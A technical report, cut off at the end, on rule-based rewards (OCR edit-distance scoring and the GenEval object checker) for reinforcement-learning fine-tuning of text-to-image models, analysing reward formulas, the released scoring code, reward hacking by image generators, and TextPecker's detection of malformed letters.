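# Rule-based rewards in text-to-image training: OCR accuracy, GenEval and the limits of adversarial training

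## How rewards are used to train text-to-image models

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train the model on a large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further to increase a reward, which is a score computed for each image it generates. A rule-based reward uses a procedure that is fixed in advance and checks one task. For example, it might use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in the image and compare it with the words in the prompt. It might also use an object detector, as the GenEval benchmark does, to check whether the image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Such rewards take little compute, but they don't measure most of what makes an image good.

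### From noise to an image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion or flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add noise to real images and have a network predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, usually adding a little fresh randomness. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe flow matching as the deterministic alternative, in which the network learns a direction of travel from noise to image and generation follows it.

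The training step for flow matching is short enough to write out. Take a real image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$, pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 .$$

The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt, and is trained to predict the direction $v = x_1 - x_0$ by minimizing the squared error. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and steps back along the predicted direction to $t=0$. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open model that many experiments start from, takes 40 steps by default, according to *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). With an ordinary deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image.

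### Why fitting images does not ensure spelling or counts

The squared error measures average closeness to the training data, and it gives no special weight to the letters on a sign or the number of cups on a table. This hardly matters for most of an image, because small errors of shape or texture usually leave the object recognisable, as *UltraText Bench* (2026) points out. In text, however, a single wrong letter makes the output unacceptable, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

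Image generators misspell words partly because of the input they receive. The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, usually takes in tokens, which are whole words or chunks of words with no record of their letters. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) tested how much spelling information such encoders retain in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*. With the encoder frozen, the largest T5 model, whose encoder Google's Imagen used, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly, compared with 98% for ByT5, which reads individual bytes. T5 did badly on common words because most of them are single tokens. An image model could in principle learn the spellings from images, but it would have to learn each token separately, and could only learn tokens that appear in captioned images. Image generators with character-aware encoders beat their competitors by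 more than 30 percentage points on rare words.

The best systems have since improved a lot. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) shows clear and accurate lettering from Gemini, though many models still fail and the errors get worse as the text gets longer. An automatic judge often gave GPT Image 2 the maximum score, but *UltraText Bench* found visible mistakes in some of its top-rated images.

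Counting gives a cleaner test of whether more data would help. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted between 1 and 50 copies of an object onto plain grey backgrounds, so that every caption gave the correct number, and fine-tuned three models of 2.5 to 12 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 such images. Exact counting accuracy stayed below 23% in every configuration, and using more than 5,000 images tended to lower it. The results show that correct captions and a bigger model are not enough by themselves, but the fine-tuning was light, at 10,000 steps, so they do not rule out that enough data would work.

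Zhao and colleagues blame counting errors on the starting noise, because in their fine-tuned models a given noise sample tended to produce a particular number of objects whatever the prompt asked for. Yue and Vance (2026) qualify this for models as released in *Same Layout, Different Count*. They used the same noise to generate images for prompts requesting different numbers in five open models, and had people count the objects in 3,088 of the images. For requests of two to eight objects, the prompt with the larger number produced more objects in 80–99% of the pairs whose counts differed. For requests of twelve to thirty, the models drew the exact number in only 0–21% of images. At these larger numbers, the noise still determined the layout in SD3.5-M, but changing the requested number altered the count about as much as changing the noise did, and in no consistent direction.

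Commercial systems also become less accurate as the requested count rises. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) scored five of them on a scale where 1 is a perfect count. For a single kind of object, the best system scored below 0.75 on requests for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100. The second figure is less certain because human counters disagree considerably above 50 objects. The OpenAI images date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3.

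### Three sources of a reward

If resemblance to a data set is the wrong target, one can train on the right one directly. This was the argument of Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x_0$ for the finished image and $r$ for the reward. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward of its own images:

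$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\big[\, r(x_0, c)\,\big].$$

Any procedure that returns a number can serve as $r$. How it computes that number will matter later, in particular whether the procedure is differentiable, meaning that it has a derivative describing how a small change in its input or parameters changes its output.

| Source of the reward | What it takes in | Parameters that training may change | Differentiable? |
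|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule (OCR accuracy, GenEval) | The generated image, and the requested words or objects | None; any recognition networks inside it stay frozen | Usually not, because it ends in a comparison or a count |
| A network trained on human preferences (PickScore) | The generated image, and usually the prompt | Yes, though most runs keep them frozen | Yes |
| A discriminator trained during the run | Generated images, with reference images as examples of the real or the good | Yes, updated as the generator changes | Yes |

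PickScore, the preference reward that comes up most often, is a version of the image-and-text network CLIP, fine-tuned on people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Its parameters are ordinary network weights, so they can be frozen or trained further while the text-to-image model trains.

Fixed rules usually have no usable derivative, but some do, depending on the steps inside the rule and how they are programmed. JPEG compression, for example, is a fixed procedure, and the versions in common software libraries have no usable derivative. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes a rewritten JPEG algorithm that does have one, and reports fine-tuning a generator through it.

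*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) classifies rewards differently, putting vision-language models, which answer questions about an image, in a separate group from preference rewards and object detectors. A frozen vision-language model that always gets the same question is close to a rule that uses a very large recogniser. The paper also calls rewards for images mostly "non-verifiable", whereas the Flow-GRPO paper calls GenEval and OCR accuracy "verifiable rewards". The two papers disagree less than these labels suggest. Anyone can check that the OCR model recovered a given string and that the formula gave a given score, but these checks don't establish whether the picture is a good answer to the prompt.

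### Generator against discriminator

The discriminator comes from an older way of training image generators. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed to train two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a noise sample $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that it came from the training data rather than from $G$. Their objective is

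$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a low probability. Training therefore updates the parameters of $D$ to raise the sum. $G$ affects only the second term, so its parameters are updated to lower that term. The two updates alternate, and the original experiments used one step of each at a time.

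For a fixed generator $G$ whose images have density $p_g$, the best possible discriminator $D$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, if both networks are flexible enough and $D$ reaches this optimum at each step, $p_g$ converges to $p_{\text{data}}$, and $D$ then returns ½ for every image. In practice, $D$ rejects generated images so confidently early in training that $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat and $G$ learns little from it, so $G$ can maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If $G$ trains for too long without an update to $D$, it may end up producing only a few distinct images.

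In this scheme, the discriminator improves using the derivative of $D$ with respect to its own parameters, and the generator improves using the derivative of $D$ with respect to its input image, which passes back into $G$. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) accordingly describes both players as functions differentiable in their inputs and parameters. A discriminator can also train a generator without the derivative with respect to the image, because reinforcement learning needs only the value of the reward. Black and colleagues mention earlier work by Fan and Lee that trained a diffusion model this way, with a discriminator's output as the reward.

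In this report, "adversarial training" means alternately training the generator and its reward model against each other. The phrase often refers to a different technique, in which a classifier is trained on deliberately perturbed inputs to make it robust.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a generator raises its reward without making the improvement that the reward is meant to measure, or while degrading qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with a reward that relied on LLaVA, a vision-language model, to recognise what was in the picture. The generator began to write the number into the image. One sample has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The writing misled LLaVA about the count, so the reward went up even though the number of turtles was still wrong.

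Papers define reward hacking differently. Hong and colleagues define it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that makes performance on the true objective worse. The Flow-GRPO paper defines it as a loss of image quality or diversity, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) as images that people judge to be worse although their scores have risen. The choice of definition affects what an experiment can detect. If a prompt asks for a different number of turtles, a well-painted picture of eight might still pass any test of image quality, and one would have to count them to notice the error.

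### From file size to spelling

Rule-based rewards entered this kind of training in 2023, when Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision and makes the steps that led to high-reward images more likely. The researchers wanted a goal that was easy to compute but that prompting could not achieve, so they based the reward on the image's JPEG file size. Captions rarely mention file size, so a model cannot learn from them what a small file looks like. Because all images had the same resolution, file size depended only on compressibility.

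Rewarding file size worked, but it had side effects. When Stable Diffusion v1.4 was rewarded for small files, it dropped the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. Rewarding large files made it add noise and sharp edges until the images were unrecognisable. Black and colleagues had no general remedy for this and hand-picked the last version of each model before it deteriorated. They also trained on a predictor of aesthetic quality fitted to 176,000 human ratings, so rules and preference networks were both in use from the start.

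Flow-GRPO (May 2025) replaced file size with rewards for tasks that users care about. It adapted Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language models, to flow-matching models. GRPO compares several samples for one prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The paper trained SD3.5-M separately on GenEval, on OCR accuracy for short texts on signs, and on PickScore. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%, with "very little reward hacking" by the paper's own measures. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed, where GenEval and text rendering have become standard tasks.

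In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained with Flow-GRPO on the OCR reward did worse than the original model in a human evaluation of aesthetics and image quality. Their own method, Adv-GRPO, still updates the generator with GRPO but also trains the reward model during the run, as a discriminator between generated images and high-quality reference images. They use PickScore as the trainable reward model and exclude OCR accuracy and GenEval because they consider such metrics "inherently deterministic and non-differentiable" and therefore unsuitable for adversarial training.

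That claim seems right but needs testing, because the reasons given for it are open to doubt. A discriminator with fixed weights is also deterministic, and GRPO never uses the reward's derivative with respect to the image.

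## OCR accuracy as a reward

To compute an OCR reward, a formula compares the string of characters that an OCR program reads in the image with the target, which is the text that the prompt asked for. The comparison uses the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, which is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The Flow-GRPO paper defines the reward as

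$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right),$$

where $N_e$ is the edit distance between the two strings and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the target.

Suppose a prompt asks for a bakery sign with the words "Fresh Bread", which has 11 characters including the space. If the OCR program outputs "Fresh Braed", two substitutions correct it, so $r = 1 - 2/11 \approx 0.82$. A perfect match scores 1, and anything that needs 11 or more edits scores 0. Because the formula divides by the length of the target, one wrong letter lowers the reward by 1/3 in a three-letter word but by only 1/30 in a 30-character phrase.

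### How the released code computes the score

The formula does not specify how to treat capitals, spaces or extra words, so the answer depends on the code. VeRL-Omni's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to an open library for this kind of training, describes the Flow-GRPO prompts as a plain text file with one prompt per line and the target in double quotation marks. A copy of the Flow-GRPO scorer, Pref-Restoration's *ocr.py*, turns each prompt and image into a reward in five steps:

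1. The code takes the text between the first two double quotation marks as the target. If the prompt quotes a second phrase, that phrase has no effect on the score.
2. PaddleOCR, an open-source OCR program set to English, reads the image. The code joins the pieces of text that it returns into one string.
3. The code removes the spaces from both strings and converts them to lower case, but keeps punctuation.
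4. If the target appears anywhere inside the recognised string, the code sets the edit distance to 0. Otherwise it computes the distance and caps it at the length of the target.
5. The reward is 1 minus the distance divided by the length of the target. If the OCR step fails with an error, the reward is 0.

Without the space, "Fresh Bread" has 10 characters, so "Fresh Braed" scores 0.80 here instead of 0.82. "FRESH BREAD" and "freshbread" both score 1, so the reward does not train the generator to get capitals or word spacing right.

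The fourth step has the largest effect. If the full target appears in the image, other text does not lower the reward, so "Fresh Bread Open" scores 1. If the image misspells the target, the extra letters count as edits, and "Fresh Braed Open" scores only 0.40. A comment in the code describes the cap as a one-character penalty for unrelated text, but a distance at the cap reduces the reward to 0.

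The scorer in VeRL-Omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026) uses the same substring rule and cap, but replaces PaddleOCR with a vision-language model. By default, that model generates its output with some randomness (a sampling temperature of 0.7), so the same image can receive different scores on different runs. This is a small exception to the claim by Mao and colleagues that metrics such as OCR accuracy are "inherently deterministic", because the text extraction may not be deterministic even though the string comparison is. Updating an ordinary OCR program can also change its output. The Flow-GRPO installation instructions, as reproduced by ecosyste.ms, specify PaddleOCR 2.9.1, and another version might read the same sign differently.

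### Repeated letters

Researchers ran into trouble with repeated text before Flow-GRPO existed. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, trained a generator to draw single characters in the style of a film poster, so that a designer could, for example, carry a metallic English title over into Korean. Their reward was the probability that an OCR model gave to the intended character. With this reward alone, the generator produced many small copies of the same letter. Choi and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty

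$$d(n) = e^{-(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of characters that the OCR model detects. An image with one character keeps its full reward, an image with two keeps 37% of it, and an image with three keeps 14%.

This penalty suits a task in which the right number of characters is always one. A phrase would need a different penalty, such as one on the gap between the detected and target lengths. The Flow-GRPO code has no such penalty. Its substring rule gives an image with "Fresh Bread" on ten signs the same score as an image with it on one. The formula printed in the paper would give 0 to an image with just two copies, because removing the second copy and the space before it takes 12 edits. The code therefore allows an exploit that the printed formula would prevent. Leniency is defensible, though, because a realistic bakery window may contain other lettering that the prompt neither requested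 nor ruled out.

### Matching words instead of strings

Comparing whole strings also makes the score depend on the order in which the OCR program lists the text. A poster may have several blocks of lettering with no obvious reading order, and a correct poster can lose most of its reward because the program started with the wrong block.

Several benchmarks and rewards therefore compare word by word. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, credit this approach to LeX-Art, which pairs up words and penalises those left without a partner, and to TIIF-Bench, which made the resulting score less sensitive to differences in text length. Their own version is

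$$S_E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(t,p)} \text{NED}(t,p) + U}{\max(|T|, |P|)}.$$

Here $T$ contains the words in the target and $P$ the words found in the image. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of words with the lowest total cost. NED is the normalized edit distance between the two words in a pair, from 0 to 1, and $U$ is the number of unpaired words, whether missing from the image or extra. Negative results are set to 0.

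The three ways of scoring can disagree considerably. For the target "Fresh Bread", they give the following results:

| Text that the OCR program outputs | Formula in the Flow-GRPO paper | Released code | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Braed | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bread Fresh | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Fresh Bread Open | 0.55 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fresh Braed Open | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Fresh Bread Fresh Bread | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

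Word matching penalizes extra and repeated words without reducing the score to 0, which seems a reasonable compromise. But it ignores word order, so an image that says "man bites dog" scores 1 when the prompt asked for "dog bites man".

*VAR RL Done Right* (2026) uses another word-level design, though its generator is neither a diffusion nor a flow-matching model. It converts the words to lower case and divides each edit distance by the length of the longer string, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 without a cap. Its reward is the sum of a completeness term and a similarity term, minus a penalty. The completeness term takes into account the OCR program's confidence in each word, whereas the Flow-GRPO code discards text with zero confidence and counts all other text equally.

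Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of word matching while keeping the OCR program the same. Word matching raised the average $S_E$ after training from 0.602 to 0.644 on FLUX.1[dev], an open text-to-image model, and from 0.470 to 0.482 on SD3.5-M. Some gain is unsurprising because the test used the same kind of matching as the reward.

### What a perfect score leaves out

An image can score 1 even if its letters are malformed. Suppose the "a" on the bakery sign is missing its right-hand stroke. If the OCR program still outputs "Fresh Bread", then $N_e = 0$ and $r = 1$. The reward is calculated only from this text, so the defect doesn't affect it. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) gives an example in which a vision-language model inferred the intended Chinese character from the words around it, and the malformed character contributed a perfect 1.00 to the reward.

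The score also doesn't depend on where the text is. An image with "Fresh Bread" written in the sky above the bakery could still get full marks. Font, colour and size matter only if they affect legibility, as does the rest of the picture. A generator can therefore gain reward by making the lettering easier to read even if the rest of the image gets worse. According to *GDRO* (2026), models trained with Flow-GRPO on this reward tend to enlarge, embolden and straighten the text, while other elements of the scene shrink or vanish. Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues (2026), in *DualHeads*, compare samples from several reward-trained models on the Flow-GRPO text prompts. One model prints the words on flat black plates, and another adds an unrequested word. The examples in both papers were selected to contrast with the paper's own method, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

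### TextPecker and malformed letters

*TextPecker*, the February 2026 paper that supplied the word-matching formula above, is mainly about malformed letters. Zhu and colleagues describe two errors that OCR programs and vision-language models make when reading them. The systems often use their knowledge of language to output the word that was probably intended, even when strokes are missing or misplaced. They also tend to skip text that is too blurred or distorted to recognise with confidence. The paper argues that both errors lower the edit distance and so inflate the reward.

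The argument is clearly right about the first error, but the second is less simple. Skipping illegible text lowers the edit distance only if that text was not part of the target, such as scribbles on a shelf behind the sign. If it was part of the target, the OCR output lacks its letters and the distance goes up.

To find out how well existing systems notice malformed characters, the researchers built a test set of 1,061 items, some of them whole images and some marked regions of an image. They gave the vision-language models explicit instructions to transcribe the text and put a marker in place of any malformed character. An answer counted as correct if the number of marked characters was close enough to the true number: for ten malformed characters, anything from 7 to 14. The F1 score combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best possible result. For whole images, the scores were as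 follows:

| Reader | English F1 | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 (an OCR program from the PaddleOCR family) | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.162 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before fine-tuning | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned as TextPecker | 0.862 | 0.925 |

An ordinary OCR program is built to output characters, not to mark defects, so the test's design almost guarantees it a score near zero. The results for the general models are more informative, since these models had the instructions and still missed most of the defects. They date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The test is also loose, because it checks how many characters a reader marks but not which ones.

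TextPecker is a vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 1.4 million examples. They made two versions, from Qwen3-VL-8B and from InternVL3-8B. About 690,000 of the examples came from images by eight generators. Annotators started from OCR output and marked the malformed characters by hand. These examples were not enough for Chinese, which has more than 8,000 characters, each with its own arrangement of strokes. The researchers therefore wrote a program that deletes strokes from a character, swaps them or inserts strokes from another character. It produced about 550,000 malformed examples, and another 180,000 examples showed correct text. When the researchers fine-tuned InternVL3 on the hand-marked examples alone, its recall on Chinese text fell from 0.927 to 0.849. With the synthetic examples, it rose to 0.962.

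Deliberately irregular lettering remains difficult to assess. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which supplied none of the training data, TextPecker reached an F1 of 0.752 under normal conditions but only 0.571 on extremely stylised lettering. A decorative "a" may depart from the usual form as much as a malformed one, and there is no agreed standard for telling them apart.

The reward that Zhu and colleagues build on this reader has two parts. The first is the word-matching score $S_E$, now calculated from TextPecker's transcription, in which a marker replaces each malformed character and so counts as an error. The second is a structural score

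$$S_Q = \text{clip}\left(1 - \omega\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\; 0,\; 1\right),$$

where $N_a$ is the number of malformed characters, $N_P$ is the number of all characters in the image, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. The multiplier $\omega$ is 5, so $S_Q$ falls to 0 once a fifth of the characters are malformed. The total reward is $0.5\,S_E + 0.5\,S_Q$.

If TextPecker marks the damaged "a" on the earlier sign, "Bread" has one error in five characters, which makes $S_E = 0.9$. One malformed letter in ten makes $S_Q = 0.5$, and the total reward is 0.70, compared with 1 from an ordinary OCR reward. The sign that says "Fresh Braed" in well-formed letters gets $S_E = 0.8$ and $S_Q = 1$, for a total of 0.90. One damaged letter therefore lowers the reward three times as much as two well-formed letters in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues chose a large multiplier because strong generators seldom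 malform a character, but the result is jarring when they do. Some people would probably still prefer the sign with the damaged "a".

### How much the new reward adds

The researchers then used Flow-GRPO to train three generators, once with an ordinary OCR reward and once with the TextPecker reward, keeping the reader frozen both times. They tested the trained generators on 314 English and 417 Chinese prompts, with four images for each prompt. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the structural score with $\omega = 1$, roughly the share of well-formed characters, and the second is the word-matching score.

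| Generator | Before training | OCR reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, English | 0.671 / 0.265 | 0.940 / 0.462 | 0.959 / 0.506 |
| FLUX.1[dev], English | 0.672 / 0.336 | 0.976 / 0.602 | 0.988 / 0.719 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 / 0.729 | 0.989 / 0.827 | 0.992 / 0.837 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 / 0.810 | 0.953 / 0.874 | 0.973 / 0.897 |

The paper's most prominent figures compare the generator trained with the TextPecker reward to the untrained generator. By that comparison, FLUX.1[dev] gains 38.3 percentage points in word matching. The gain over training with the OCR reward, which is the more relevant baseline, is 11.7 points. For Qwen-Image in Chinese, the gains are 8.7 points over the untrained generator and 2.3 points over the OCR reward.

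An ordinary OCR reward already removes most malformed letters from the two weaker generators. On FLUX.1[dev], it reduced the share of malformed letters from about 33% to 2.4%, and the TextPecker reward reduced it to 1.2%. Presumably, badly malformed letters often cause misreadings, which lower the OCR reward. The flaw that the paper identifies is real, but it concerns the defects that remain after the OCR reward has removed the crude ones.

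TextPecker supplied both the reward and these measurements, so a generator that had learned to exploit TextPecker's errors would also do well in the table. The benchmarks' own readers provide a check, and their scores mostly agree with the table. On FLUX.1[dev], replacing the OCR reward with the TextPecker reward raised the score on OneIG-Bench from 0.754 to 0.845 and on LongText-Bench from 0.736 to 0.811, but the score on CVTG-2K hardly changed.

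The two kinds of measurement give opposite results in one case, SD3.5-M on CVTG-2K. The benchmark's own accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the TextPecker reward than with the OCR reward, but TextPecker's word-matching score was 7.8 points lower. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to ordinary text-reading models, which overrate malformed text. That explanation fits poorly with their own structural scores. If malformed letters had inflated the benchmark's accuracy, one would expect more of them from the TextPecker-trained model, but the two models' structural scores were almost identical (0.943 and 0.944).

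The researchers also added the parts of the reward one at a time. On FLUX.1[dev], with word matching already in place, replacing the OCR program with TextPecker raised the word-matching score from 0.644 to 0.702 and the structural score from 0.976 to 0.984. Adding the structural term then raised them by only another 0.017 and 0.004. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching to TextPecker, which marks malformed letters, even though the reward at that stage only compared words.

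Training with the new reader is only slightly slower than with the OCR program, taking 5.52 hours instead of 5.40 for a hundred steps on SD3.5-M. But the reward still covers only the text, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on it alone makes the images worse in other respects.

### Finer measures of letter shape

*TextVerifier* (2026) reports a starker contrast for Chinese, after training Qwen-Image on prompts with at least 35 characters of text. A reward based only on recognition raised the share of correctly drawn characters from 0.812 to 0.822, while a reward that also judged their shape raised it to 0.915, about as high as the TextPecker reward did. Here too, the paper measured these shares with its own verifier. Still, the result fits the TextPecker data, in which the OCR reward helped weak generators far more than strong ones. A Chinese character can lose a stroke and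 remain recognisable, so a recognition reward can miss more defects.

*Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* points out that using one marker for all malformed characters gives a character with one wrong stroke the same marker as a scribble, so the reward is no higher for a character that is nearly right. The paper instead describes each character as an arrangement of radicals, the components of Chinese characters, and compares the arrangement in the image with the correct one. A character with most of its components in place gets partial credit.

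*TextAlign* (2026) asks a vision-language model a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the image has any recognisable text, whether any characters are severely distorted, and whether any are missing, added or replaced. Models of this kind missed most malformed characters in the TextPecker test, although answering a direct question about severe distortion may be easier than marking every defect.

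*TextRefine* (2026), which edits the text on product posters, again bases its reward on the recogniser's probabilities. When the task is to replace a single character, it crops the poster to the box where the new character belongs and uses the highest probability that the recogniser assigns to the right character at any position in the crop. A missing stroke can then lower the reward slightly even if the recogniser still picks the right character. The reward closely resembles the one that produced the many small letters in 2024. Cropping prevents copies elsewhere on the poster from raising the reward, but a second copy inside the box is not penalised because only the highest probability counts.

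## GenEval as a reward

GenEval checks the objects in a picture, while an OCR reward depends only on the lettering. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the scorer to compare finished models, and other researchers later used it as a training reward. Some scoring errors are acceptable in a benchmark because they partly cancel out in an average over many images. A reward applies to each image separately, and if its errors are biased in one direction, training pushes the generator in that direction.

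### The prompts

A script generated all GenEval prompts by filling templates with random words. It produced 100 prompts for each of six tasks, and 553 remained after Ghosh and colleagues removed duplicates.

| Task | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a backpack |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four microwaves |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle |
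| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog |

The prompts use the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train object detectors. Counting prompts specify two, three or four objects. The ten colours exclude grey because grey objects in generated images tend to look nearly black or white. Since the script combines words at random, some prompts describe scenes rarely photographed, such as an orange giraffe next to a white baseball glove.

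Each prompt comes with a list of the required objects, counts and colours in a fixed format. The scorer uses this list instead of interpreting the prompt, which removes one source of error that affects scorers based on language models.

### From an image to a verdict

The scorer first detects objects with Mask2Former, a network trained on COCO, which outlines each object and gives it a category, a bounding box and a confidence between 0 and 1. For most tasks the scorer keeps every detection above 0.3. That threshold worked badly for counting, because the detector tends to put several extra boxes on a group of similar objects. Ghosh and colleagues therefore raised it to 0.9 for counting prompts, which increased agreement with human annotators from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

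Counting prompts require the exact number of objects. The other tasks set no upper limit, so an image with three books and two laptops is scored as correct for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

For position prompts, the scorer compares the centres of the two bounding boxes. If object $A$ has its centre at horizontal coordinate $x_A$ and a box of width $w_A$, and likewise for $B$, then $B$ counts as right of $A$ when

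$$x_B > x_A + c\,(w_A + w_B), \qquad c = 0.1 .$$

Left, above and below work the same way, except that above and below use heights instead of widths. If a teddy bear is 100 pixels wide and a dog 200, the dog counts as right of the teddy bear only if its centre is more than 30 pixels to the right of the teddy bear's centre. Without this margin, two merged objects would count as side by side if their centres differed by a single pixel, although annotators did not see such objects as offset.

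The scorer determines colours with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It crops the image to the bounding box, replaces everything outside the object's outline with plain grey, and compares the result with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for each of the ten colours. It then chooses the colour with the closest match. Cropping and masking are essential when an image contains two objects of different colours. On attribute binding, agreement with annotators rose from a kappa of 0.01 with the whole image to 0.49 with the cropped and masked object.

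The scorer gives an image 1 if every required element is right and 0 otherwise. Ghosh and colleagues generate four images per prompt, average the scores within each task, and then average the six task scores. For a failed image, the scorer also outputs a reason, such as a missing object or a wrong colour, but this doesn't affect the score.

GenEval's verdict does not measure how well the objects are drawn. An image of two dogs can pass for "two dogs" even if one of them has two faces. Some newer evaluators, including *DynEval* (2026), score image quality as well as the match to the prompt.

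### Graded credit in Flow-GRPO

For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues generated training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of the objects. They gave more weight to the tasks that SD3.5-M did worst on. Out of every 17 training prompts, 7 were about position, where SD3.5-M got only 24% of images right before this training. Another 5 were about counting, 3 about attribute binding, and 1 each about colours and pairs of objects. They left out single objects because the model already got 98% of them right.

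They also replaced the binary verdict with a graded reward. For counting prompts it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects that the detector finds and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt. For "a photo of four giraffes", the two versions compare as follows:

| Giraffes detected | Binary verdict | Graded reward |
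|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.25 |

The last row follows from the formula as printed, which has no floor at 0. Because the formula divides by the requested number, one missing giraffe lowers the reward by 0.25 when the prompt specifies four giraffes and by 0.50 when it specifies two.

For position and colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward if the object count is correct and the rest if the position or colour is correct too. An image with one dog and one teddy bear gets some credit even if the dog is on the wrong side, whereas the benchmark gives it 0. The paper doesn't specify how large each part is. Its wording suggests that an image can lose the reward for containing extra objects, which would make the training reward stricter than the benchmark in this respect.

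Graded credit helps because GRPO learns from differences in reward between images for the same prompt. If every image in a group gets 0, the group provides no information about which images to make more likely. Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24, so if a generator satisfies a prompt 24% of the time, almost every group will contain at least one success, and a binary reward works well enough. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, about 79% of groups will contain no success ($0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$). With graded credit, training on those groups can still favour an image with three giraffes over an image with one.

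The graded reward also limits the damage from some detection errors. Suppose an image shows four giraffes, but the detector's confidence in one of them is only 0.88, so the scorer counts three. Under the binary verdict, the image fails completely, while the graded reward drops by a quarter. These advantages are plausible but unmeasured, since Liu and colleagues don't compare training on graded and binary rewards.

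### Agreement with people in 2023

To test the scorer, Ghosh and colleagues collected five annotations for each of 1,200 images. A third of the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a third from IF-XL, another diffusion model. CLIP retrieved the rest from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images. Annotators counted the objects, identified their colours, described their relative positions and rated the overall match with the prompt from 1 to 4.

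GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while any two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time on average. The researchers compared GenEval with CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and the prompt. They converted CLIPScore into a yes-or-no verdict using the best cut-off for each task, and it agreed with the annotators 80% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval reached 91% and CLIPScore 87%.

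An overall lead of three or four points is small for a scorer with so much more machinery. The results for individual tasks make a better case for it:

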